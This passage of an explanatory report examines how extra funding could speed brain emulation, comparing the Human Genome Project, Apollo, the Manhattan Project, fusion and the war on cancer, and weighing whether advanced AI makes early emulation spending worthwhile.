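| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Shorten the imaging, but not the chemistry |
| Checking that an emulation learns correctly over long periods | No estimate | Run more tests at once, but not shorten a single test |

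The first four steps overlap a little because the mouse and human scans both include tissue preparation. If we count that preparation only once, the four steps come to between 7 and 20 months.

The steps also have to happen in order. Researchers need some working rules for how neurons change before they can build a mouse emulation worth testing. They then need a successful mouse emulation before they risk a human brain, because they can't go back to collect anything they missed.

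Each failure adds another round of changing the method, scanning another mouse and testing the result. The memo describes two months per round as optimistic. At that rate, ten years would allow 60 consecutive rounds, but the team that recorded and mapped a single larval zebrafish needed hundreds of attempts. Schons expects dozens of steps that depend on one another, any of which could go wrong.

A larger budget can sometimes let a team run trials in parallel instead of one after another. Suppose a team has four possible staining methods, one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time takes 7.5 months on average and up to a year, while testing all four at once takes three months but costs up to four times as much. Parallel testing works only if the team can list the options in advance, which it can't do if the right method becomes apparent only after the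 first three have failed.

Long-term learning is the hardest ability to test quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models by how long they can keep learning, from seconds through days to years, and a complete model would have to keep learning for years. Researchers could record real animals in advance to avoid delay, but they would still have to run the emulation through the same period. By the memo's estimate, a human emulation could run at up to about five times the speed of a real brain, so a test covering one year would take at least ten weeks.

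Current simulations run far slower than a real brain. The Fudan model needed about two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. At that speed, a test covering one day would take four months, and a test covering one year would take 120 years. More computers could run many copies of a test, but the later days of each test can't begin until the earlier ones have finished.

### Buying before the price falls

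A larger budget can save time in a second way, by letting a project buy something before it becomes cheap. Suppose, as in the hardware dates of the 2008 roadmap, that the price falls steadily whatever the project spends, and that it halves every *d* years. With a budget *k* times as large, the wait for an affordable purchase is shorter by:

*d* × log₂(*k*) years

Each doubling of the budget therefore saves *d* years, and each tenfold increase saves about 3.3 × *d* years.

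In the roadmap's slower trend, the price of computing halves every 1.9 years. Prices are now about three years behind that trend, so since 2008 they have halved roughly every 2.3 years. At these rates, a computing budget ten times as large brings the purchase forward by six to eight years.

Sandberg mentions that accepting a slower emulation would have the same effect. An emulation running at half speed needs half as many calculations per second, so a project could afford the processing power about two years earlier. But the project would still need enough memory for the whole brain, and tests of long-term learning would take twice as long.

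The cost of connectomes has fallen more slowly, halving per neuron about every five years. At that rate, a project with ten times the budget could afford a map about 17 years sooner. If a human map cost $100 billion today, a project with $100 billion could order it immediately, one with $10 billion would wait until about 2043, and one with $1 billion until about 2059.

Extra money saves more years when prices are falling slowly, because slower progress makes *d* larger. The five-year figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing a worm with a fish. The formula also assumes that prices fall without the project's help. If they fall mainly because laboratories gain experience, early purchases would also make later ones cheaper.

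### When understanding comes last

Both formulas apply to things a project can buy, which do not include an understanding of the brain. In about a third of the scenarios in Sandberg's 2014 model, neuroscience is the last requirement to be met.

The next table uses the $100 billion map as an example. For simplicity, it leaves out the time needed to do the scan and build the model.

| Neuroscience ready | Emulation with $10 billion for the map | Emulation with $100 billion for the map | Years saved |
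|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2043 | 2026 | 17 |
| 2035 | 2043 | 2035 | 8 |
| 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 0 |

In the last row, the smaller budget would produce the map seven years before anyone could use it. Spending $90 billion more would lengthen that wait to 24 years.

Sandberg treats progress in scanning and neuroscience as separate once research begins, but he suggests that a better model might link them, because each would help the other. If he is right, an early map would bring the 2050 date forward. The effect could be large, but nobody has measured it. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still cannot emulate it, so an early map may not help much.

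Neuroscience funding also has no equivalent of *d*. A funder can estimate how many microscopes $1 billion will buy, but not how many years it will take off the search for the rules of learning. More laboratories could test more ideas at once, which would probably help, but funders can't expect ten times the budget to produce the answer in a tenth of the time.

### Projects for each size of budget

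*State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists projects that more money could pay for. The amounts in this selection are minimums, not full cost estimates.

| Budget | Examples |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | Workshops, a catalogue of public data sets, agreed tests for brain models, small prizes |
| $1 million | An organisation to coordinate the field, missing electrical recordings from worms, flies and fish, labels for about 100 molecules |
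| $10 million | New focused research organisations, a complete worm project, 5 to 20 insects each recorded and scanned, a map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain |
| $100 million | An insect-sized emulation, a first mouse connectome, studies of how to predict activity from structure |
| $1 billion | A mouse emulation, partial human connectomes, an automated facility for scanning brains |
| $10 billion | An international programme for human emulation, in about a decade or more |

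Many of the cheaper projects address the weakest assumption, that researchers know which data they need. Tests that researchers agree on would show whether one model is better than another. Recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects would show how much individual brains differ. The most expensive projects mainly add capacity, which is useful only once researchers know what to measure.

Some prices are uncertain even within the same group of publications. The summary prices an insect-sized emulation in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, while Schons's essay gives about $100 million. The summary also lists studies of how structure predicts activity at $100 million or more, but Schons expects tens of millions to be enough for useful ones. These studies may show whether a mammal can be emulated without recording its whole brain, so a funder would want a better estimate of their cost before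 choosing between them and another connectome.

The summary puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. That looks too low, since the US BRAIN Initiative alone had $680 million in 2023. Emulation receives only a small part of this spending, so a $10 million grant can still make a large difference to it.

A funder with $1 billion today could start worm, fish and insect projects at the same time, because none depends on the others. It could also order a mouse connectome, but that connectome might lack a label that later turns out to be necessary. The mouse emulation would still have to wait until one of the smaller projects had shown which measurements a working model needs.

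## What other large research programmes show about money and speed

Governments have several times tried to get a scientific result sooner by spending heavily on it. The closest case to brain mapping is the Human Genome Project, on which Sandberg based his ten-year estimate for scanning. The project turned slow laboratory work into something like factory production.

### The genome project's plan and results

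The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. Its planners told the US Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). NHGRI was describing its own success, but the budgets and dates are public.

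That $2.7 billion was not the price of a genome. It covered all US spending on the project, including new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics, and it left out what other countries spent. NHGRI has separately estimated what the sequences themselves cost:

| What the money bought | Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| First human sequence, including the preparatory maps | 2003 | $500 million to $1 billion |
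| The draft stage alone | April 1999 to June 2000 | $300 million |
| A second finished sequence by the same methods (hypothetical) | 2003 | $50 million |
| A finished sequence (hypothetical) | 2006 | $20–25 million |
| A draft sequence | 2006 | $14 million |
| A draft sequence | late 2015 | under $1,500 |

The first genome therefore cost 10 to 20 times as much as a second would have in the same year. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost roughly three to six times as much as the next.

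Biologists understood the task well when they started the Human Genome Project. They had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and had used Frederick Sanger's method of reading it since 1977. The project never had to replace that method, though NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* says the project greatly improved it. In the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore had estimated that the work would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* says this would have been about right if the technology had stayed at its 1985 level.

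### When the money made a difference

The Human Genome Project's first five-year plan called for about $200 million a year for about 15 years. The Department of Energy's *Budget* shows that US funding did not reach that level until 1995. Between 1991 and 1994 the project received $658 million, 18 per cent less than planned, but it still finished early.

Researchers spent much of that time mapping the chromosomes and improving their methods. In 1996 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a three-year, $60 million pilot study at six centres. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported that the centres were to read about 3 per cent of human DNA in the first two years, and that NIH would expand the work only if they succeeded. By October 1998, eight years into the project, laboratories around the world had finished about 6 per cent of the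 genome.

Sequencing then became much faster. In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories, and Wellcome made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre in Britain for the next 12 months. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* put the cost of sequencing by then at 20 to 30 cents a base. By June 2000 the laboratories had a draft covering 90 per cent of the genome. Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000) attributes some of the acceleration to a new generation of automated sequencing machines that had just come on the market.

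The money therefore sped up the project mostly in the last five years, after the pilots had shown that the method worked. If Congress had paid for full-scale sequencing in 1990, the money would have gone to slower and more expensive machines.

The Human Genome Project also changed how it divided its money. In 1988 an expert panel wanted to split the funds among competing laboratories because it thought competition would improve the technology faster than a single factory-like centre would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*. By 2000, when the work was mostly production, five centres did most of the sequencing.

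The early finish also depended on how the planners defined "complete". Goodman (1998) reported in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that it would mean the portion of human DNA that existing technology could copy and read. The 2003 sequence covered 92 per cent of the genome, and a different consortium filled in the rest 19 years later, in March 2022. NHGRI had explained in 2003 that closing these gaps would take individual research projects and new technologies instead of more industrial sequencing. Brain mappers may face a similar delay with the tracing errors that software can't correct.

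### The effect of a private competitor

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome faster than the public project. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports that the public project's supporters first dismissed the challenge, then announced plans to produce their own draft by the end of 2001, roughly Celera's deadline, and to finish the sequence in 2003 instead of 2005. Six months later they moved the draft's date up to spring 2000.

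The people in charge of the public project gave reasons other than Celera for its faster progress, although the timing suggests that Celera sped it up. Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI, told Goodman that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but that the public project would have kept its new date even if Celera had dropped out. Richard Gibbs, who ran one of the main sequencing centres, pointed out that the project was already two years ahead of schedule. In CORDIS's *Human genome project accelerates towards goal*, Michael Morgan of Wellcome attributes the earlier draft to pooled expertise and more money for the British and American centres. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that some researchers also credited the race.

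These explanations overlap, because a rival can prompt funders to release more money. If Gibbs was right, the finished sequence would have arrived in about 2003 anyway. Celera probably had more effect on the draft, whose planned date moved about 18 months earlier within a year of the company's announcement.

Competition also hindered some later work. Celera claimed intellectual property rights over the genes it had sequenced until the public project sequenced them too, a period of up to two years. In *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Williams (2012) compared these genes with those the public project had sequenced first, and found that the rights reduced subsequent research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

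Celera was also not a fully independent test of what a private company could do. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* reported that Celera used the public data in its own assembly. Critics quoted in yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* argued that it could not have finished in three years without that data. A company that set out to map a mouse brain faster than the public programmes might speed them up too, but it would probably also rely on their data and software.

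### Why sequencing became so cheap

Most of the fall in sequencing costs came after the project had ended. Between 2003 and 2006, the price of a finished genome roughly halved as the old method steadily improved. Between 2006 and late 2015, the price of a draft fell more than 9,000-fold, halving every eight or nine months. New machines that read DNA in a different way caused this faster fall. NHGRI had been funding the search for such methods since October 2004, according to its *$1,000 Genome Program*.

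This supports spending on new mapping methods as well as on more microscopes of the existing kinds. It does not show that a first human connectome would become cheap in the same way, because the funders of the first genome paid the old price and only later customers paid less.

The first human genome also made later ones cheaper. Laboratories now usually read a person's DNA in short pieces, compare them with the reference sequence and record the differences. This works because human genomes are similar enough. The wiring of two brains differs much more, so a finished connectome would help train software to recognise neurons but could not serve as a template for tracing the next brain.

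### How far a brain map resembles a genome

The comparison with the genome project works best for mapping a mouse brain. BRAIN CONNECTS, the US mapping programme, would have to go from about 2 per cent of a mouse brain to all of it between 2028 and 2033. The genome project went from 6 per cent to a finished sequence in four and a half years, so five years is not an absurd timetable. But the US spent about $1.9 billion on the genome project in its last five years, about 13 times what BRAIN CONNECTS has for its first five years.

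Sandberg recommended checking his scanning estimate against other projects that had scaled up a measurement technique. The genome project moved from pilots to industrial production between 1996 and 1999, so the stage his estimate covers lasted four to seven years there. His average of ten years is cautious for a mouse brain but looks too short for a human one. The genome laboratories had finished 6 per cent of the job by the time they expanded. The same share of a human brain is 72,000 cubic millimetres, or about 144 whole mouse brains, and researchers have so far imaged one cubic millimetre.

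Schons points out that the steps in mapping a brain (slicing, imaging and tracing) work in much the same way across species, whereas recording neurons often requires a new breakthrough for each animal. Genome sequencing methods also worked across species, which let researchers practise on bacteria, yeast and worms before they finished the human sequence.

Errors matter more in a brain map than in a genome, however, because a missed branch can cut a neuron off from thousands of its connections, while a misread base usually affects one letter. The reference genome also combines DNA from 20 people, with 70 per cent from one of them. Mappers can't combine brain tissue from different people in this way, because a nerve fibre that leaves a block of one person's tissue doesn't continue in a block of someone else's.

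The most important difference is that the genome project set out only to produce a sequence, which it did, whereas an emulation is the equivalent of a computer model of a living cell. Biologists published the worm's genome in 1998, and nobody has yet used it to build a complete digital worm. The genome project is therefore good evidence about the cost and timing of connectomes, but weak evidence about those of emulations.

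### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The two most famous crash programmes succeeded roughly on time. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's administrator, James Webb, estimated the cost at about $20 billion. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and the programme cost about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion in today's money.

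The Apollo programme had a goal that anyone could see had been met or missed, and the physics of travelling to the Moon was centuries old. Engineers still had to invent a great deal, but by the time of Kennedy's speech the United States had already put an astronaut into space for a few minutes and begun work on the Moon rocket's main engine.

The Manhattan Project began with less knowledge. Chemists had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Later that month President Roosevelt approved the full programme, based on a report that listed about $500 million of spending and gave a good chance of producing bombs in the first half of 1945. The first test took place in July 1945, slightly later than forecast. By then the project had cost about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion today), four times the early budget.

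The Manhattan Project spent much of its money on pursuing several approaches at once. It built plants to enrich uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium, because nobody knew which route would work. In 1944 physicists found that the gun design they had planned for plutonium would fail, so they switched to an implosion design that a small group had already been developing. If they had tried one design at a time, they would have had to start a new one from scratch.

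Building and running the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced known materials on an industrial scale, took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget. Los Alamos, the laboratory that did the new science of designing the bombs, took about 4 per cent. A human emulation project might similarly spend most of its money on imaging and much less on modelling. But the Manhattan physicists could use equations to estimate how much material a bomb needed, whereas brain modellers don't yet have equations for estimating how much detail an emulation needs.

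### Fusion power and the war on cancer

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for generating electricity by fusing light atoms. It gave a different date for a demonstration power plant at each level of funding:

| Funding level in the 1976 plan | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
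| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Research at whatever level was available | Possibly never |

These conditional forecasts are unusually clear. In 1980 Congress went further and passed a law that set a goal of building a demonstration fusion plant by the end of the century and recommended spending $20 billion over 20 years, but it never provided the money. By 1997 annual US spending on magnetic fusion was about half its mid-1980s peak, even before adjusting for inflation. No country has built a demonstration plant.

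Supporters of fusion often cite the plan as proof that fusion is late because the government spent too little on it. Nobody met the plan's conditions, so its dates are untested, but other evidence suggests they were too optimistic. Experiments after 1976 showed that heated plasma often leaked energy faster than physicists had hoped, and researchers in Germany found a better way of confining it in 1982 partly by accident. ITER, a fusion experiment that 33 countries are building in France, has had much steadier funding. It was originally due to start operating in 2016, but in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. Extra money in the 1980s would probably have brought fusion closer, but nobody can say by how many years.

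Supporters of brain emulation could end up with the same kind of excuse. If nobody has emulated a human brain by the late 2040s and the investment that Schons assumes has not been made, they will be able to blame the funders, while sceptics will be able to blame the science.

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled, from $233 million in 1971 to over $750 million in 1976. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, though the act set no such deadline.

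Researchers did not yet know what made a cell cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to aiming for the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In 1976, the year by which campaigners had hoped for a cure, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus's group showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the bird's own cells. That discovery, which nobody could have scheduled, changed how biologists understood the disease.

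The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It then fell by about a third over the next three decades because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Some of the better treatments came from research that the act had funded, but the benefit came decades after the date campaigners had in mind, and nobody has found a single cure for all cancers.

| Programme | Planned date and budget | Actual date and cost | Understood at the start |
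|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 2005; $3 billion (1991 dollars) | 2003; $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | The chemistry of DNA and a working method of reading it |
| Apollo | End of 1969; about $20 billion | July 1969; about $26 billion | The physics; short crewed flights |
| Manhattan Project | First half of 1945; about $500 million itemised | July 1945; about $2 billion | Fission and a first chain reaction, but not the best route to a bomb |
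| US fusion plan | 1990 to 2005, depending on the budget | No plant; money never paid | The basic physics, but not how hot plasma would behave |
| War on cancer | Campaigners hoped for 1976; no total budget | No general cure; spending continues | Some treatments, but not the causes |

### Why famous successes mislead

People who argue for a crash programme usually mention Apollo and the Manhattan Project because their success made them famous. Few people remember the American programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion. A small reactor was carried on test flights but never powered the aircraft. Kennedy cancelled the programme two months before he asked Congress for a Moon landing.

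An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments start 100 crash programmes and 20 succeed. If people remember 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and 8 failures. The success rate will look like 69 per cent when it is really 20 per cent.

The same problem applies to the five programmes in the table, which were chosen because they are famous. They can suggest which conditions help money speed up research, but not how often it does so. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying what happens across a whole field when its funding changes.

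### What happens when research budgets rise quickly

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion. The increases then nearly stopped, so the budget fell after inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined the results using budget and grant records.

Universities had responded to the extra money by hiring researchers and building laboratories, and the new researchers then applied for grants. Many grants last about four years, so in a year with no growth only about a quarter of the money is free for new awards. The share of applications funded fell from about 32 per cent in 1999 to 20 per cent in 2006, lower than before the doubling began. Young scientists found it particularly hard to start independent careers. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that a slower, steadier increase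 would have avoided much of this. They had no comparison group that received the same money more slowly, so their conclusion rests partly on judgement.

The genome project's US budget rose by an average of about 10 per cent a year from 1991 to 2003, compared with 15 per cent a year for NIH while its budget was doubling. Emulation research depends on a few programmes and donors, so it is more exposed to a sudden stop in funding, as the cuts to the BRAIN Initiative show.

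Extra money can also raise scientists' pay without producing much more research, because salaries make up most research spending and training more scientists takes years. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with survey data on scientists' wages from 1968 to 1994. He found that wages rose when spending did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. He calculated that ordinary estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a budget that seems to buy $100 million of extra research buys about $67–77 million.

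The effect on emulation could be larger, because the field is so small that a sudden $1 billion would start a bidding war for the most experienced people. It could also be smaller, because a small field can recruit from the rest of neuroscience and engineering in a way that a whole country's research system can't, and because much of a mapping budget would go to microscopes and storage rather than salaries.

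Recruiting scientists from other fields also costs money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) looked at NIH grants for specified topics and compared who applied with how much money was on offer and how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work. Scientists were much less likely to apply for work unlike their own, and persuading them to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But the targeted grants also tended to attract productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

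Both studies suggest that a large emulation budget would achieve less in its first few years than its size implies. But they measure pay, applications and published work, and neither estimates how much sooner extra funding would lead to a particular discovery.

### Does buying more make things cheaper?

A large programme might also lower prices by giving manufacturers more practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. If *c* is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the *n*th is:

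*c* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *b* measures how fast people learn. A 20 per cent fall with each doubling gives a *b* of about 0.32.

Many products have followed a similar learning curve, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that production lowers costs. Costs may fall for other reasons, and people buy more of a product when its price falls. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer addressed this problem in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Down Costs?* (2022) by studying US military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them to fight, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Using records of labour productivity, contract prices and unit costs, they attributed roughly half the fall in costs to growing experience and half to improvement that came with time.

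As a rough illustration, suppose manufacturers have already built 1,000 microscopes suitable for brain mapping and keep going until the total reaches 16,000, which is four doublings. If each doubling cut the price by 20 per cent, a $250,000 microscope would end up costing about $102,000. If experience caused only half of that effect, the price would fall to about $160,000. That would still be a useful saving, but a buyer who expected the whole fall would pay about $58,000 more than planned.

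The wartime evidence also comes from factories making things that engineers already knew how to design. Engineers know how to design microscopes and staining robots, but the theory of how synapses change is unfinished.

### How brain emulation compares

The genome project, Apollo and the Manhattan Project shared several advantages that help explain why money sped them up. Brain mapping has some of these, but building a working emulation of a mammalian brain has very few.

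| Condition | In the successful programmes | Brain mapping | Working mammalian emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core process worked on a small scale before most of the spending | Yes | Yes, up to a cubic millimetre | No; nobody has emulated even a worm |
| Outsiders could tell whether it had succeeded | Yes | Mostly; they can check samples of the tracing | No agreed test |
| Many teams or machines could share the work | Yes | Yes, for imaging and proofreading | Only partly; whole-brain recording and long tests of learning don't divide |
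| Teams could try alternative methods at the same time | Yes, above all for the bomb | Yes; electron and expansion microscopy | Partly; the right alternatives may be unknown |
| Funding lasted until the end | Yes | Uncertain | No committed budget |

A mouse connectome is therefore a reasonable candidate for a large, well-managed programme, especially if the 2028 pilot succeeds. A crash programme for human emulation would be more like the war on cancer. It would produce useful research, but its managers would have little basis for promising a date.

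The genome project's managers dealt with uncertainty by paying for pilots first. Their $60 million trial cost about 2 per cent of the eventual US total and tested the method that the laboratories later used on the whole genome. The nearest equivalent for emulation is the insect or larval-fish project, at about $100 million. It would be a less complete trial, because its recording methods would not work on a whole mouse or human brain.

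## Whether advanced AI changes the value of spending now

A $100 million insect or larval-fish project makes less sense if AI systems will soon be able to do the same research faster. In a LessWrong memo dated 28 April 2026, the user djbinder thinks they probably will, and calculates that $100 million spent now would bring human emulation forward by nine days at most.

### The argument for waiting

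The writer expects AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people (AGI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s. If both are right, AGI will probably come first by more than a decade.

AGI would then take over most of the intellectual work. It could trace and proofread neurons with almost no human labour, choose the most informative experiments and write better simulation software. The slow laboratory steps, such as growing neurons and treating tissue, would remain. The writer thinks these could take as little as six months if simulations replaced most of the experiments and everything worked first time, but considers more than twelve months realistic. Even the six-month version would need about $10 billion of equipment. In the memo's summary, the writer is more cautious and expects emulation to arrive several years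 after AGI, but probably not several months after.

If AGI can do the work this quickly, it will supersede most of the research done before it arrives. The writer also doubts that early money would buy the right things. A grant of $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times what the world now spends on emulation each year, and the field could not hire people fast enough to use it. If AGI is less than five years away, the writer expects early spending to have almost no useful effect.

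The most valuable early project would be working out how neurons change as they learn. Hardly anyone is working on this, and the writer suspects solving it needs AI close to AGI. A mouse connectome is easier to buy, but nobody can tell whether it includes the right molecular labels until researchers know the learning rules.

### How the memo gets to nine days

The writer guesses how much everyone else will spend on emulation before AGI arrives, and how many months all that work will take off the wait afterwards. A funder who adds $100 million gets credit in proportion to its share of the money. If others spend *R* million dollars and the whole field's work saves *F* months, the funder saves:

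*F* × 100 ÷ (*R* + 100) months

The first five columns of the table give the memo's figures, which match this formula after rounding. The last two columns use larger values of *F* than the writer's guess.

| AGI arrives in | Others spend | Funder's share | Whole field saves | Funder saves | Funder saves if the field saves 6 months | Funder saves if the field saves 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
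| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months | 1.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months | 0.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months | 0.2 months | 0.7 months |

The memo's result hardly changes for waits between 3 and 10 years, because a longer wait lets the field achieve more but shrinks the funder's share. The result depends almost entirely on the guess for *F*, which the writer has no data to support. If the field's early work would save ten times as much time, the result would be ten times as large.

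*F* is limited because early work can't save more time than the research would otherwise take after AGI. If that is one year, a saving of six months would mean doing half the job in advance. A saving of 24 months is possible only if emulation would otherwise take more than two years after AGI, which the memo's summary allows. The 12-month figure in the top row is still hard to believe, because it would mean that $200 million spent in three years, in a field that is slow to hire, saved two years of work by AGI.

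The memo's figures for other budgets don't fit the formula. It estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, but the formula gives less than 0.05 months for every AGI date in the table. For $1 billion, the memo's figure is 0.5 months. The writer seems to assume that the first few million dollars help far more than later ones, which is plausible, but doesn't explain how much more or why.

### Funding on the scale of AI investment

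The writer concedes that research spending of hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to what companies now invest in AI, would "meaningfully shift timelines", but thinks nobody will spend that much on emulation before AGI.

David Dalrymple (known online as "davidad"), who had tried to emulate the worm a decade earlier, outlined a programme of about that size at the Oxford workshop in May 2023. He described it as the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In November 2023 he discussed it with Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and the user jacobjacob in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written conversation on LessWrong. They discussed a budget of about $500 billion over 15 years.

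According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, Dalrymple wanted to scan preserved brains with expansion microscopy and fluorescent labels. Researchers would learn how to turn a scan into a working model by using slices of human brain and organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They could film a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the activity. AI would help fill in the missing parameters.

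Microscopes would account for much of the cost. The conversation includes this estimate:

- A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them elevenfold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic metres of gel.
- A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the scan would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million microscope-years.
- Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

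This assumes that every microscope lasts the full ten years. If they lasted four, the bill would be $300 billion. One participant applied a 20 per cent learning curve to all 19 doublings from the first microscope to the 600,000th, which would make the last ones cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. If manufacturers have already built 1,000, only about nine doublings remain, and the price would fall to about 13 per cent of today's.

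Faster methods have already reduced the estimate. At the best speed demonstrated so far, scanning a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years, about a seventh of the 2023 figure. Finishing in ten years would require 89,000 microscopes, which would cost about $22 billion at $250,000 each.

The participants also priced a much cheaper method, which uses X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. They estimated that one beamline (a single X-ray outlet with its instruments) would take about 3,000 years to image a human brain, so 300 beamlines at $10 million each could finish in ten years for $3 billion. This already assumes that engineers make the imaging ten times faster. But Logan Collins, who presented the method at the workshop, thought a single optimised beamline might do it in about a year. The participants wanted finer detail than he did, but they estimated that this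 explained only a tenfold difference.

### A $117 billion question

X-ray imaging is fast because X-rays pass deep into tissue, but it can distinguish very few kinds of molecule. Whether that is enough depends on the proteins in a neuron's outer membrane, which convert chemical signals into electrical ones. Dalrymple reasoned that people react too quickly for chemicals to drift far through the brain, so fast thinking must depend on electrical signals in membranes and on the short gaps at synapses. Dozens of types of membrane protein probably affect those signals, and he put the chance that they would delay the project at about 70 per cent.

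If scientists can predict the amount of each protein from a cell's shape and the size of its synapses, they can image the whole brain with X-rays and use expansion microscopy only on samples from each region, to learn this relationship. Otherwise, they would have to label the proteins throughout the brain, which would cost about 40 times as much.

This is a good candidate for early spending because the answer affects the design of any later human scan, and finding it requires measurements that no AI system could replace with reasoning alone. When asked how he would begin with $1 billion, Dalrymple listed two methods of labelling membrane proteins first. He would also have built an X-ray beamline for brain tissue, grown organoids with many types of human neuron, designed robotic assembly lines for microscopes and finished the work on the worm.

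Several readers criticised the plan in the comments. One pointed out that, over several hours, worms store some of what they learn in proteins inside the neuron, away from the membrane, so a model based on fast signals could leave out learning. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He did not think solving this would be enough to achieve the plan's purpose of preventing a disaster from AI. He wrote that he was no longer pursuing uploading, so the best-known proposal for a very fast programme lost its main advocate within six months.

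### How much of the work AI could speed up

Schons expects AI to make some parts of emulation research extraordinarily fast, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. The memo's writer largely agrees with him about the years before AGI. They may disagree about how much laboratory work would remain after AGI, though Schons does not forecast that separately.

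The value of early spending depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. Suppose emulation needs 12 years of analysis and planning, followed by 8 years of laboratory work. AI that did the analysis and planning ten times faster would cut the total from 20 years to 9.2, and even infinitely fast AI could not cut it below 8. If researchers had already completed two of the laboratory years, emulation would arrive two years earlier however good the AI was. If only one year of laboratory work is needed, as the memo assumes, early work can save months at most.

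The participants in the 2023 conversation expected AI to help with some jobs much sooner than others. They put image analysis first, because deep learning had been speeding it up since 2017, followed by modelling neural activity and steering microscopes to collect more information from each pass. They thought engineering the microscopes and slicing machines would be harder to automate. They expected AI to manage production and repairs for a huge number of instruments last, because that would take AI that could almost maintain a fleet of robots by itself.

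Even with advanced AI, three causes of delay would remain: building equipment, running experiments and working out what a failed model lacks. A model might fail because of a software error, a bad scan or a missing type of measurement. AI assistants could check for software errors and bad scans in parallel, but somebody would still have to think of the missing measurement.

Faster analysis would still help. A team that now gets stuck on one of these problems a few times a week might reach one a few times a day if AI did all the work in between. This supports the memo's view that progress after AGI would be rapid, but it doesn't show that a year would be enough. The memo's timetable allows for only one or two rounds of testing on mice, far fewer than the zebrafish project needed.

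Early data would help most if it came from slow experiments that any later project would need. Recordings of how animals learn over months are one example, because AI can't shorten the time they take.

### If AGI comes late or governments delay it

Forecasts of AGI differ by almost two decades. In July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was October 2032. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a median of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from forecasters with strong records. Both of the institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

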